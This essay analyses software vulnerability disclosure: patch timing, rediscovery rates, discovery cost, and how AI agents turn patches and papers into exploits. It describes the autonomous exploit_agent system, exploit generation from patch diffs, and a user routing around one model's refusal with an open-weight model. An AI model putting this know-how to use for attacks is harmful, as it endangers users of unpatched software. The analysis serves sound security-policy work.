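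People did not choose at random which flaws to disclose, so the comparison is open to doubt. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses data from 2001 to 2003 that the four researchers had made available. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. According to the blog, this was because people report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. The blog concluded that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch after adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor. A revised model put the figure at 63%.

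The 35% figure appears to have the wrong sign. The blog used a Cox model, which here estimates how likely a vendor is to release a patch at each moment if it has not yet done so. A positive coefficient therefore means a shorter wait. The blog's averaged coefficient for private reports was about +0.3, which makes vendors about 35% more likely to patch a privately reported flaw on a given day, rather than slower to patch it.

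The average also combines years with very different results. For a flaw of average severity, the blog's coefficients imply that a private report made a patch on a given day about 2.8 times as likely as public disclosure did in 2001, 1.4 times as likely in 2002 and 0.7 times as likely in 2003. Only the 2003 figure fits the idea that publicity makes vendors patch faster. The blog described its own model's quality as very poor, so this is weak evidence against the 2010 result. It does show that the answer can change with the period and the statistical model, so anyone planning policy around the factor of two and a half should treat it with caution.

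Faster patching helps defenders less if disclosure also brings many more attacks. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) studied this using honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attempts to break in. On average, public flaws with a patch attracted more attacks than flaws that were still secret or public flaws without a patch.

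Attacks on a secret flaw rose slowly until someone published it, then fell quickly. When a vendor patched a flaw that was already public, attacks fell at first and then gradually increased. If the flaw had been secret until the patch, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. They probably jumped because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the vendor changed, which AI agents now do much faster.

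More attacks do not necessarily mean more damage, because attacks on updated machines fail, and the honeypots recorded only attempts. They also probably missed many attacks that used secret flaws, since an attacker who knows a valuable one has good reason to save it for chosen targets and avoid random machines that might be decoys. So the study can't show whether disclosure reduces total harm. It does suggest that the days just after a patch comes out are dangerous and that vendors should help users update quickly.

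### Does finding flaws use up the supply?

All of this assumes that the flaw was worth finding, which Eric Rescorla questioned in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). Publishing a flaw leads to attacks on people who have not updated their software. It also prevents attackers from finding the flaw first and using it in secret, but that benefit is small if they would probably never have found it.

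Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers secretly using a flaw would do $10 million of harm, and that publishing it with a patch would lead to $1 million of harm among slow updaters. Publishing then reduces expected harm only if attackers had more than a 10% chance of finding the flaw themselves. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often a second party finds the same flaw (*rediscovery*). In the PHP case, several groups found the same flaws within months of one another, though they were all searching the same important program with similar tools.

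If programs contain a limited number of flaws, steadily finding and repairing them should also leave attackers with fewer to find, even if nobody can say which ones they would have found. Rescorla looked for this effect in a public database of vulnerabilities. If the supply were running down, the rate at which people found flaws in a given program should have fallen as the program aged. He could not rule out that the rate had stayed constant, and concluded that there was no good evidence that the searching had made software noticeably safer.

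Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found more encouraging evidence in *Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?* (2006). They traced flaws through fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, over seven and a half years. This let them separate flaws in the original code from flaws programmers added later. About 62% of the reported flaws were present at the start of the study period, and people reported fewer of these old flaws over time. The decline was slow, and the median lifetime of an old flaw was at least 2.6 years.

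The two results are compatible, because repairs can gradually remove flaws from old code while programmers add flaws in new code, so the total may hardly change. Rescorla's data could not separate old flaws from new ones as clearly. But OpenBSD's developers take unusual care, and a fall in reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. The OpenBSD study is good evidence that the supply of flaws can shrink in a well-kept program, but we can infer little from it about software in general.

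Recent AI searches suggest that widely used programs still contained many undiscovered flaws. The NGINX flaw had survived for 18 years in code that anyone could read. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI was already working on several other significant vulnerabilities and expected such findings to increase sharply in the coming months. If AI makes it cheap enough to search a whole program repeatedly, defenders might now exhaust the supply of flaws much faster than OpenBSD's developers did. Maintainers would still have to repair flaws faster than programmers added new ones.

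### Shorter deadlines and earlier warnings

Google's security research team Project Zero has used a "90+30" rule since 2021. A vendor has 90 days to fix a flaw before Project Zero publishes the details. If the vendor meets the deadline, users get a further 30 days to install the patch before the details come out.

In 2025 Project Zero began a trial of earlier notices. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the vendor and product and gives the date of the report and the deadline. Tim Willis, who announced the trial, wanted to shorten what he called the "upstream patch gap." A chip company may have a fix ready, but a phone maker still has to build it into its own software before users can install it. With the early notice, the phone maker knows to watch for a fix.

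Willis denied that this would help attackers, because the notices contain no technical details or attack code. That was reasonable when finding an unknown flaw in a named product took a skilled person months. It is less certain now that AI can search a whole program with little effort, since attackers can learn from a notice which program is worth searching. OpenAI warns in its plan for handling critical flaws, which Zorz described, that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability."

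Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, argued in 2026 that AI was straining the whole system of disclosure. Schneier (2026) reprinted the abstract of her article in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. AI models can find exploitable flaws at a speed and scale that repair has not matched, and many old systems are no longer supported. Hathaway wants governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate large-scale patching and invest in automated repair. She argues that defenders have limited time to repair these flaws before adversaries exploit them, so the speed of repair is more urgent than the wording of any one disclosure policy.

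Anthropic has responded by shortening its deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. Flaws reported before 2027 keep the old 90-day deadline.

The first disclosure can leave out some details. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will usually wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details. It may publish sooner if the details are already public or would help defenders stop attacks in progress, and later if the patch is unusually hard to install.

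The deadlines are also flexible before a patch exists. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is 7 days, which can be extended by another 7. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator.

The PHP flaws show how demanding a 30-day deadline can be. Counting from Calif's report on 11 August, the deadline would have been 10 September, or 24 September with a 14-day extension. PHP released its patches almost four weeks after the later date. Anthropic could have allowed more time under its exceptions for unusually complex repairs and for flaws that affect many projects. But if the most important flaws often need exceptions, the 30-day limit will put less pressure on vendors than it appears to.

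Anthropic also tries to limit the burden on maintainers. A human researcher normally confirms each finding before the company sends it, and the report includes a suggested patch where possible. Anthropic will not send a project many reports without first trying to agree on a pace. For a small team like PHP's, the pace matters as much as the deadline, because fifty accurate reports with 30-day deadlines could leave little time for each flaw.

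OpenAI drew a different lesson from the PHP case. It already had a policy for reporting flaws in other people's software, announced in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). In October 2026 it proposed a five-stage process for critical flaws that affect many products at once. As Zorz described it, maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having advanced AI models look for ways around it. Selected organisations then get a head start. For example, a hosting company might test a temporary protection while a security firm writes filters to block attacks. The responders then bring in governments, and once the plans are settled, maintainers tell a wider group of distributors and operators. The last stage begins when the patch is out, with public guidance and help for those installing it.

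The maintainers decide which organisations to tell early based on how many others each one protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant gets only the information its job requires. The group reconsiders the timetable if the flaw leaks, if attackers start using it, or if slow repairs put users at greater risk.

This process protects more people before the public notice than a simple report to the vendor would, but every added participant is another possible leak. Information leaked twice during the PHP embargo, through a video published by mistake and an early release by a trusted distributor. OpenAI has not decided how long the secret period should last. It has asked maintainers, researchers and operators for advice on that and on how to weigh wider early notice against the risk of leaks. It also asked how to repair old versions that no longer get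 updates, and whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a flaw to patch their own systems when they have lost administrative access.

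## Which attackers gain: the cost of discovery and the skill to use a result

Attackers gain most from a publication when they would not soon have had the result without it. Anyone deciding whether to publish therefore needs to estimate the *discovery cost*, meaning the time, skill and money an actor would need to find the result without the publication. Attackers rarely announce what they know, so most of the evidence is indirect.

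### Three ways to get an unpublished result

Shevlane and Dafoe list three ways an attacker could have a result even if a researcher did not publish it ("counterfactual possession"): discovering it, getting it from another attacker, or reading it in somebody else's publication.

A software flaw is more likely to be discovered than a scientific result, because flaws are usually easier to find and there is a constant supply of them. Two parties can also find the same flaw at almost the same time. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other (Herr, Schneier and Morris, *Taking Stock*, 2017).

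Sharing passes a discovery on to people who could not have made it. Attackers can sell what they know, and thieves can take it from them. A group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools and flaws held by the US National Security Agency, and one of those flaws made the WannaCry worm possible. Shared flaws may also stay secret for less time. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined a private group's collection of secret flaws with working attack code. The flaws in the whole collection stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, but those the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years, possibly because the sellers already knew the flaws and could tell others.

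The third route, publication by somebody else, is the most disputed, because researchers can use it to excuse almost any release.

### The Goldilocks zone

The first two factors in the expected-harm expression also show where the Goldilocks zone lies. For an attacker with skill s, let a(s) be the chance of being able to use the published result and d(s) the chance of having it without the publication. The gain from publication is then

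gain(s) = a(s) · (1 − d(s))

Both a and d rise with skill, so the gain is usually largest somewhere in the middle. Shevlane and Dafoe describe two cases in which it is largest at one end of the skill range instead. In the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have found the result. Hardly any attacker would otherwise have had it, so d is close to zero and the most skilled attackers gain the most. In the "script kiddie" case, named after the slang for people who run attack tools written by others, using the result takes hardly any skill, so a is close to 100% for everyone and novices gain the most.

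With invented numbers, the gains look like this:

| Attacker | Ordinary result | Einstein case (d = 0%) | Script kiddie case (a = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (a = 100%, d = 90%) | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Intermediate (a = 80%, d = 10%) | 72% | 80% | 90% |
| Novice (a = 5%, d = 0%) | 5% | 5% | 100% |

The attack code for the NGINX flaw was close to the script kiddie case, at least for servers without memory protection. If only a few people could have made a discovery and somebody releases it as a tool that anyone can run, all three attackers gain the full 100%.

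### One paper, three attackers

An AI publication can include an insight, code and trained weights, and each of these most helps a different group of attackers, those who have the skill to use it but could not have produced it themselves. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to clone a voice from a few seconds of a noisy telephone call, and training the model costs several million dollars. The table gives invented probabilities that each attacker could use the method within a year.

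| What the laboratory publishes | State agency | Criminal group | Lone novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| The insight | 95% | 15% | 0% |
| The insight and the code | 97% | 55% | 1% |
| The insight, the code and the weights | 98% | 95% | 30% |

The agency gains 45 percentage points from the insight and only 3 from everything else, because it can write its own code and pay for the training. The criminal group has a good programmer but no speech researcher. It gains 10 points from the insight, 40 from the code, and another 40 from the weights, which save it the cost of training. The novice gains almost nothing until the weights are released, and even then has to get the model running. An AI agent that could build the system from the paper might change that.

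Withholding only the weights would therefore make almost no difference to the agency. It would hold the criminal group at 55% and keep out nearly all novices. Withholding the code as well would hold the group at 15%, but it would also somewhat hinder legitimate users.

These percentages are difficult to estimate for a real paper. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested absorption directly. They withheld some details from *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, watched experienced engineers try to rebuild their method from the public paper, and concluded that rebuilding it would take substantial further research.

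### Does secrecy matter if states can find the result?

Secrecy can still matter when capable states would find a dangerous result anyway, although a common argument for openness holds that it is then pointless. Suppose the state agency already has the voice-cloning method. Every entry in the first column of the table is then 100%, and the agency gains nothing from publication. The other two columns stay the same, so what those attackers gain from publication does not change.

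Suppose 200 criminal groups and 10,000 novices would misuse the method. Publishing everything would give it to an average of 180 more groups and 3,000 more novices, even if states already knew it. Whether that matters more than what states do with the method depends on how much harm each attacker can cause.

The argument about states is stronger when the harm requires a state's resources. If a result is useful only to someone with a satellite network, publishing it does little to help petty criminals. But states differ, and a result that one agency already has may still be new to many others.

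If a hostile state already has a method, that can even be a reason to publish it, provided that a remedy exists and defenders do not know that anybody has the method.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Software provides the best measurements of whether people would have had a result without its publication, because vendors record who reported each flaw. Herr and colleagues collected records of 2,679 flaws in four programs, nearly all rated high or critical in severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties reported it.

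| Software | Period | Flaws | Rediscovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from an October 2017 revision. The first version counted some duplicates that Google's automatic testing system produced and some reports that one person had sent twice. Removing them lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

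The rates probably still understate how often people find the same flaw. A second finder has little reason to report a flaw that has already been patched, and criminals have no reason to report one at any time. Records are also incomplete. OpenSSL's list, for example, credits only one of the two finders of Heartbleed. On the other hand, some people submit the same flaw under several names to collect more rewards, and researchers who follow one another's work are not fully independent.

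Ablon and Bogart got a lower figure. They studied more than 200 flaws that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016, and checked what share other people had also found and made public. The median share was 5.76% over one-year intervals and 0.87% over 90-day intervals. When they treated all 14 years as one interval, the share was 40%.

The median yearly rate of 5.76% looks low for flaws that last 6.9 years on average. If a flaw faced the same risk of exposure every day, that average life would give it a 13.5% chance of becoming public in its first year, more than twice the median rate. A quarter of the flaws lasted no more than about 18 months, which suggests that the early risk was higher still. The yearly rates also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. So 5.76% is a poor estimate of the chance that any particular flaw will become public within a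 year.

Another difference is that Herr and colleagues asked whether any two people had reported the same flaw to the vendor, whereas Ablon and Bogart asked whether the public had found flaws that one skilled group was keeping secret. That group chose flaws it could turn into working attacks, and it may have used different search methods from people who report flaws for rewards. Reported flaws probably include more that are easy to find. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws but 28.1% of those in the next category down.

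The choice of figure can change the decision. In the earlier example based on Rescorla's argument, the break-even point was a 10% chance of rediscovery. Herr and colleagues' overall rate is above that point, and Ablon and Bogart's yearly median is below it. The higher figure is probably better for a flaw that a researcher found by ordinary methods. An intelligence agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret has more reason to use the lower one. Neither study measured how often criminals find the same flaws as researchers.

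### Rediscovery with AI tools

Both studies predate AI systems that can search large programs for flaws, and many maintainers now report far more duplicates. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), said that reports to the Linux kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. He said that most were now correct and that, for the first time, duplicates arrived daily, with two people reporting the same flaw. Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat wrote on Openwall's mailing list that independent groups were finding the same flaws while these were still under embargo.

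In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing program Samba, estimated that people report "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws more than once. This is the nearest thing to a rate, and it is well above the 12.7% from 2017, but it is one developer's impression of one project.

The security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let anyone shop for free at an online store and learned that ten people had reported it before him within six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. He asked how many others had found it and kept quiet. But people tell stories like this because they are striking. A contributor signing as ROI AI had a different experience, writing in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that they had sent about a dozen flaws to one major project and that nobody had yet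 called any of them a duplicate.

Duplicates would increase even if AI only brought in more searchers. If each of n other people has an independent chance p of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each searcher independently has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one other searcher finds it is about 10% with ten others and 63% with a hundred. AI tools may raise each searcher's chance, and people who use the same tool are likely to find the same flaws, so their chances are no longer independent.

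Experiments support this up to a point. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten inexpensive AI models source code containing 95 flaws that AI had already found. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts. All ten together found 85, and three cheap models sharing twelve attempts found 70 for $66, or less than a dollar per flaw. But the researchers told the models which files to examine, which removed much of the work of searching a large program. They also work for AISLE, the security firm whose system first found the flaws. Flaws that one AI system has found may also be easier than average for another to find.

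The chance of rediscovery differed greatly from flaw to flaw. When the models also had a short briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and all ten missed another 11. Most of the 21 were in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP, while nine of the 11 were in C, the language of much of the older infrastructure software. Stronger models can still miss difficult flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to public reports about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws. Even when given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

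The same tool doesn't always give the same results either. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), when a model found a flaw that the security company Snyk's own scanner had also flagged, the flaw appeared in all five identical scans 85% of the time. Only 14% of the models' other findings appeared in all five, though some of these other findings may have been false alarms. Two people running the same model will probably both find the obvious flaws, but one may find an obscure flaw that the other misses.

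All of this concerns researchers finding the same flaws as other researchers, but to judge a publication we need to know whether attackers would have found them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It compares a small group of large US firms, which Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, mainly with Chinese firms that could not use it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. Outside researchers who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it afterwards. The firms may have found the same flaws first, or the researchers may have moved on because they expected the firms to do so.

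The number of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited did not change after the launch. The share of disclosed flaws exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, but doubling the number of disclosures would by itself have lowered it to 0.7%, so most of the fall comes from the increase in disclosures. This suggests that attackers were not already using most of the additional flaws, although the data covers only attacks that somebody noticed. Frequent duplicates among researchers may therefore lead us to overestimate how many flaws attackers already have.

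That could change as the tools spread. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SoK* that open-weight models matched the first systems that could find software flaws without human help after about 10 months, or about 14 months if the standard is an expert's accuracy. They also counted 10,326 people credited in public records of software flaws between January and October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. People who had never been credited before received 70% of the credits. Some of these newcomers may already have been skilled, and fewer than half of the records name a finder. Still, the figures are consistent with AI having helped many people find flaws they could not have found before.

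In terms of the Goldilocks zone, a lower discovery cost raises d for attackers of middling skill, so they learn less from a publication. For this reason, Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw found with a language model as already public, according to Lbath and colleagues. On the other side, Bagnall pointed out that AI also makes it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement, so coordinating fixes is still worth doing to protect users from opportunistic attackers with little skill. Those attackers may not know about a flaw even if many researchers could find it.

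### "Someone else will publish it soon"

Shevlane and Dafoe's rule is that researchers should decide whether to publish as if they were deciding for the whole field. Under this rule, they can't justify publishing on the grounds that a rival is likely to publish, or that their paper adds little to what is already in print.

The *marginal-risk* approach assesses how much risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology, such as closed models and web search. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set it out for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

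GPT-2 is a good test of both the cost of discovery and the skill needed to use a result. While OpenAI was withholding the larger versions, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and released their own version. They wanted to show that withholding the weights was futile because an attacker could easily do the same.

Under the marginal-risk approach, everything the students' release gave to people who could not have trained such a model would count, if no comparable model was already public. Shevlane and Dafoe would ask whether every team capable of rebuilding GPT-2 should release it. If not, it wouldn't matter to them that another team might have released it a month later. But they would count the students' point about attackers, because an attacker who can rebuild a model has the first route to counterfactual possession. The students' success was evidence that attackers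 with similar skills and computing power could rebuild the model, but not that anyone else could.

The two approaches differ more over what OpenAI should have done next. Once the students' weights were public, the marginal risk of releasing OpenAI's own came only from what its model could do that theirs could not. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule would disregard the students' release, but nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded. The marginal-risk approach is more sensible for this decision, because withholding a model prevents little harm when attackers can download a close substitute.

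Comparing each release only with what was already available can miss the combined effect of many releases. Suppose ten laboratories, one after another, each publish a small improvement that increases the number of capable attackers by 7%. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they nearly double the number. A field that judges every paper only against the previous one would never reach a point where it stopped publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is better suited to this problem, at least where laboratories can act together.

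A reasonable compromise is to count what is already public and to be much more sceptical of predictions that someone else will soon find the same result. For software flaws, such predictions used to be doubtful: in the 2017 data, about seven in eight serious flaws had no second report on record. They are more believable now for flaws that AI can find. Lbath and colleagues note that in October 2026 three parties had reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. A laboratory that relies on such a prediction should be able to say who else is close and how far behind they are. Even if a rival is six months away, publishing now gives attackers the result six months earlier, and defenders could have used that time to prepare if the laboratory had told them privately.

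## AI agents that turn published findings into working attacks

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a terminal and a web browser, to pursue a goal over many steps. Agents affect the offense–defense balance because they can do much of the work of turning a published weakness into a working attack. That work used to stop most people who read a security notice from misusing it.

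### From a notice to an attack

A security notice names the product, the affected versions and the general kind of problem, but it rarely explains how to exploit the flaw. An attacker still has to find the faulty code, work out how to reach it from outside, write something that triggers the flaw, and get that to work on a real machine.

An AI agent can try to turn a software patch into an attack. It can compare the program's code before and after the patch, guess what the programmers wanted to prevent, and write a trial attack, known as an *exploit*. It can then run the exploit against its own copy of the program, read the error message and try again. Novices could always follow instructions for an attack, but they could not tell why it failed. They don't need to know why if an agent tests and corrects its own work.

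Such agents make attackers more likely to be able to use a published result. The increase is largest for people with little skill, so the Goldilocks zone now includes people who could not have written any of the attack themselves.

### What a description was worth in 2024

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a public description of a flaw helped an agent exploit it. They collected 15 known flaws in open-source software, including several in website plugins, and set up vulnerable copies of the software in an isolated environment. Their agent consisted of GPT-4, standard tools such as a browser and a terminal, and 91 lines of code.

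Given the public description of each flaw, the GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%). GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models failed on all 15 even with the descriptions. For someone who could only run the GPT-4 agent, the published descriptions raised the chance of success by 80 percentage points.

The description helped the agent exploit flaws as well as find them. Without it, the agent still identified the correct flaw in five cases, but turned only one of those into a working attack. It also took about as many actions without a description as with one (21 on average, compared with 24), although the task was much harder. Fang and colleagues suspected that the model was running out of working memory, and expected better planning and helper agents to improve the results. If they were right, the 7% success rate without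 descriptions was due more to the limits of one early agent than to how well the flaws were hidden.

The 87% success rate allowed for repeated attempts, and the agent succeeded only 40% of the time on a single attempt. It could also search the web, so it may sometimes have found instructions someone else had written. The researchers could include only flaws they had managed to reproduce.

An average attempt cost $3.52, or $8.80 per successful attack. Fang and colleagues estimated that an expert would cost $25, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. The saving is modest, but an attacker can run hundreds of copies of an agent at once, and experts are scarce.

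The same research group then tried teams of agents that passed messages to each other. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), these teams exploited flaws for which they had no public description. Simecek and colleagues showed that by 2026 even inexpensive models were good at finding flaws, though the researchers told the models which files to examine and did not ask for working attacks. A repeat of the 2024 experiment would probably show a much smaller gap, mostly because the lower number would have risen.

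### The cohttp fix

In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026), a maintainer of cohttp, a library for handling web traffic in the OCaml programming language, describes seeing suspicious requests arrive minutes after making a fix public in August 2026. The flaw was a path traversal, which lets a specially written request reach files outside the folder a server is supposed to share. Someone had found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable model, and Madhavapeddy received a private report through the trading firm Jane Street about a week before the fix came out.

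Madhavapeddy asked Fable to look for other problems in the same code. Fable refused because Anthropic blocked this kind of security work for people outside Project Glasswing, its programme of access for selected defenders, and Madhavapeddy was not a member. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, found several related problems. Madhavapeddy's agent also produced a working exploit against a local server in under a minute.

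Madhavapeddy then posted the proposed fix publicly so that other developers could review it. Review normally takes a few days, and a release follows a week or two later. Within about ten minutes of the post, Madhavapeddy's own website was receiving requests that matched the flaw. The corrected version, cohttp 6.3.0, came out on 22 August.

The ten-minute figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Automated scanners constantly try path traversal on websites, so some of these requests might have arrived even if the fix had not been published. Madhavapeddy thinks automated programs were watching public code repositories. That would explain the timing, but a server log cannot show whether an AI agent wrote the requests.

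The test with DeepSeek is more convincing because Madhavapeddy knew exactly what the agent had started with. It suggests that an agent needs only a general idea of what kind of flaw to look for and where to look. Madhavapeddy concludes that a question on a mailing list or an odd change to the code could now be enough to set off an attack. Simon Willison, quoted in Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), thought this speed incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes. But Madhavapeddy had the private report and knew the code well. A stranger who had heard only that something was wrong with cohttp would have had more to search.

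Fable's refusal hindered the person trying to repair the software but would not have stopped an attacker willing to use DeepSeek, because open-weight models could do the same task for an ordinary flaw like this one. Refusals by hosted models still help with tasks that open-weight models cannot do.

### A system that attacks patched flaws by itself

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, gives evidence that one attacker had automated the whole process. Google's researchers found a system called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the system keeps comparing the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it identifies a likely flaw, it drafts an exploit and runs it without needing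 a person to approve any step. Two months earlier, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

The operator had connected exploit_agent to several AI models. Some ran locally, where no provider could refuse a request or notice a suspicious pattern.

Nobody knows how much harm exploit_agent did. The server held data stolen from victims, but that data may have been stolen with ordinary tools, also on the server, for guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked websites. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, also reports that a comment in a configuration file described exploit_agent as a pilot.

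Google's researchers think attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on patched flaws than to look for unknown ones. A patch narrows the search to the lines that changed, whereas someone looking for an unknown flaw might have to examine the whole program and might find nothing.

Other attackers use ready-made agent systems that developers released for companies to test their own security. These systems can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics based on how the target responds. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors since at least August. Anyone who can install such a tool can use it without understanding the flaws it exploits.

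Skilled groups gain more from the volume of work AI can do. The Next Web reported that APT45, a North Korean state group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check whether exploits worked.

These systems are still easy to detect, because they leave distinctive traffic and traces of code. They also fail often. Markovic describes many AI-written exploits that don't work, despite claims that they do. We therefore can't infer from a successful demonstration how often an unskilled attacker would get into a real company.

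### How soon attacks follow publication

Himanshu Anand, the analyst who reported the free-shopping flaw, also built a working exploit in 30 minutes, with a language model's help, from the code changes in several patches to React, a widely used web framework. According to The Decoder, this used to take experienced engineers days.

Attackers can be nearly as quick. Madhavapeddy cites a flaw in marimo, a tool for writing Python programs, that attackers first tried to use nine hours after it was disclosed, although nobody had published an exploit. For a flaw in Langflow, an AI development tool, attackers took 20 hours. Attackers had already used two flaws in PaperCut's print servers in late August, and security researchers generated working exploits for them with language models within a day of disclosure. Riley reports that a separate attack campaign began four days after disclosure and hit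 hundreds of organisations. The security firm GreyNoise believes the attackers used language models to build their exploits.

Somebody moved fast in all of these cases, so we can't infer from them how soon a typical flaw is attacked. The best-known average is the *mean time to exploit*, the gap between the release of a patch and the first known attack. It was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* puts it at minus seven days.

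A negative average means that attackers often used flaws before there was a patch, not that they had become faster at turning patches into attacks. Suppose attackers use half of exploited flaws 30 days before the patch and the other half 16 days after it. The average is then minus seven days, although nobody has built an attack from a patch in less than two weeks. The fall since 2018 could come from more attacks on secret flaws, faster use of patches, or both. *M-Trends 2026* also draws on investigations from 2025, before exploit_agent and the other cases above.

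### Research papers without code

Publishing a paper without its code used to stop people who could not write the code themselves from using the result. An AI agent that can rebuild the system from the paper removes some of that protection.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research. Agents had to write the programs, run the experiments and match the results of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, without using the original code. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21% of the available credit on average. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6%.

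Those models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how much protection not releasing code gives now. A laboratory could test this for a particular paper by giving the draft to a current agent and seeing how much it can rebuild. Davies and colleagues did something similar with human engineers before publishing their jailbreaking method. A test with agents would be cheaper, and the laboratory could repeat it whenever a stronger model came out.

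In the voice-cloning example's table of invented numbers, publishing only the insight gave the criminal group a 15% chance of using the method, and adding the code raised this to 55%. If an agent that could write the code from the paper raised the first figure to 50%, withholding the code would lower the group's chance by 5 percentage points instead of 40.

Withholding the weights would still matter, because an agent does not supply the money or the data for training.

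Agents also find it harder to build something that works from a paper than from a patch, because testing takes longer. An exploit for a small web program succeeds or fails within seconds, and the agent can immediately try again. Someone reproducing a speech model may have to train it for days before learning that one setting was wrong. If the paper leaves out ten such settings, the agent has to guess all of them, and wrong guesses cost money. Attacks that trick an AI model into breaking its rules are quick to test, like software exploits, because an agent can send a prompt and see the answer immediately. Leaving out the code therefore probably gives the least protection for papers about these attacks.

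Fang and colleagues described their agent's tools and design in the public paper but left out its detailed instructions, which they offered on request. In 2024 this would have delayed someone who could not write good instructions for an agent, but current models can write them.

### Why the net effect is ambiguous

AI agents make a published result easier for attackers to use, which raises the harm from publishing it. Agents also make it easier for attackers to discover the result on their own, so they learn less from its publication.

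The Linux flaw Dirty Frag shows both effects. In late April 2026 a team called Xint Code published another Linux kernel flaw, Copy Fail, which it had found in a one-hour AI scan. About a week later Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag. Kim had agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors so that they could prepare patches together. The Decoder reported that the embargo failed within hours because other people had independently discovered and published the same class of flaw. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

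If Kim had stayed silent, people who already knew about the flaw could still have exploited it. But some of those who attacked in the 24 hours after the publication had probably learned about the flaw from it. It isn't clear whether the others who found the flaw used AI, and the publicity around Copy Fail may have led more people to search the kernel that week.

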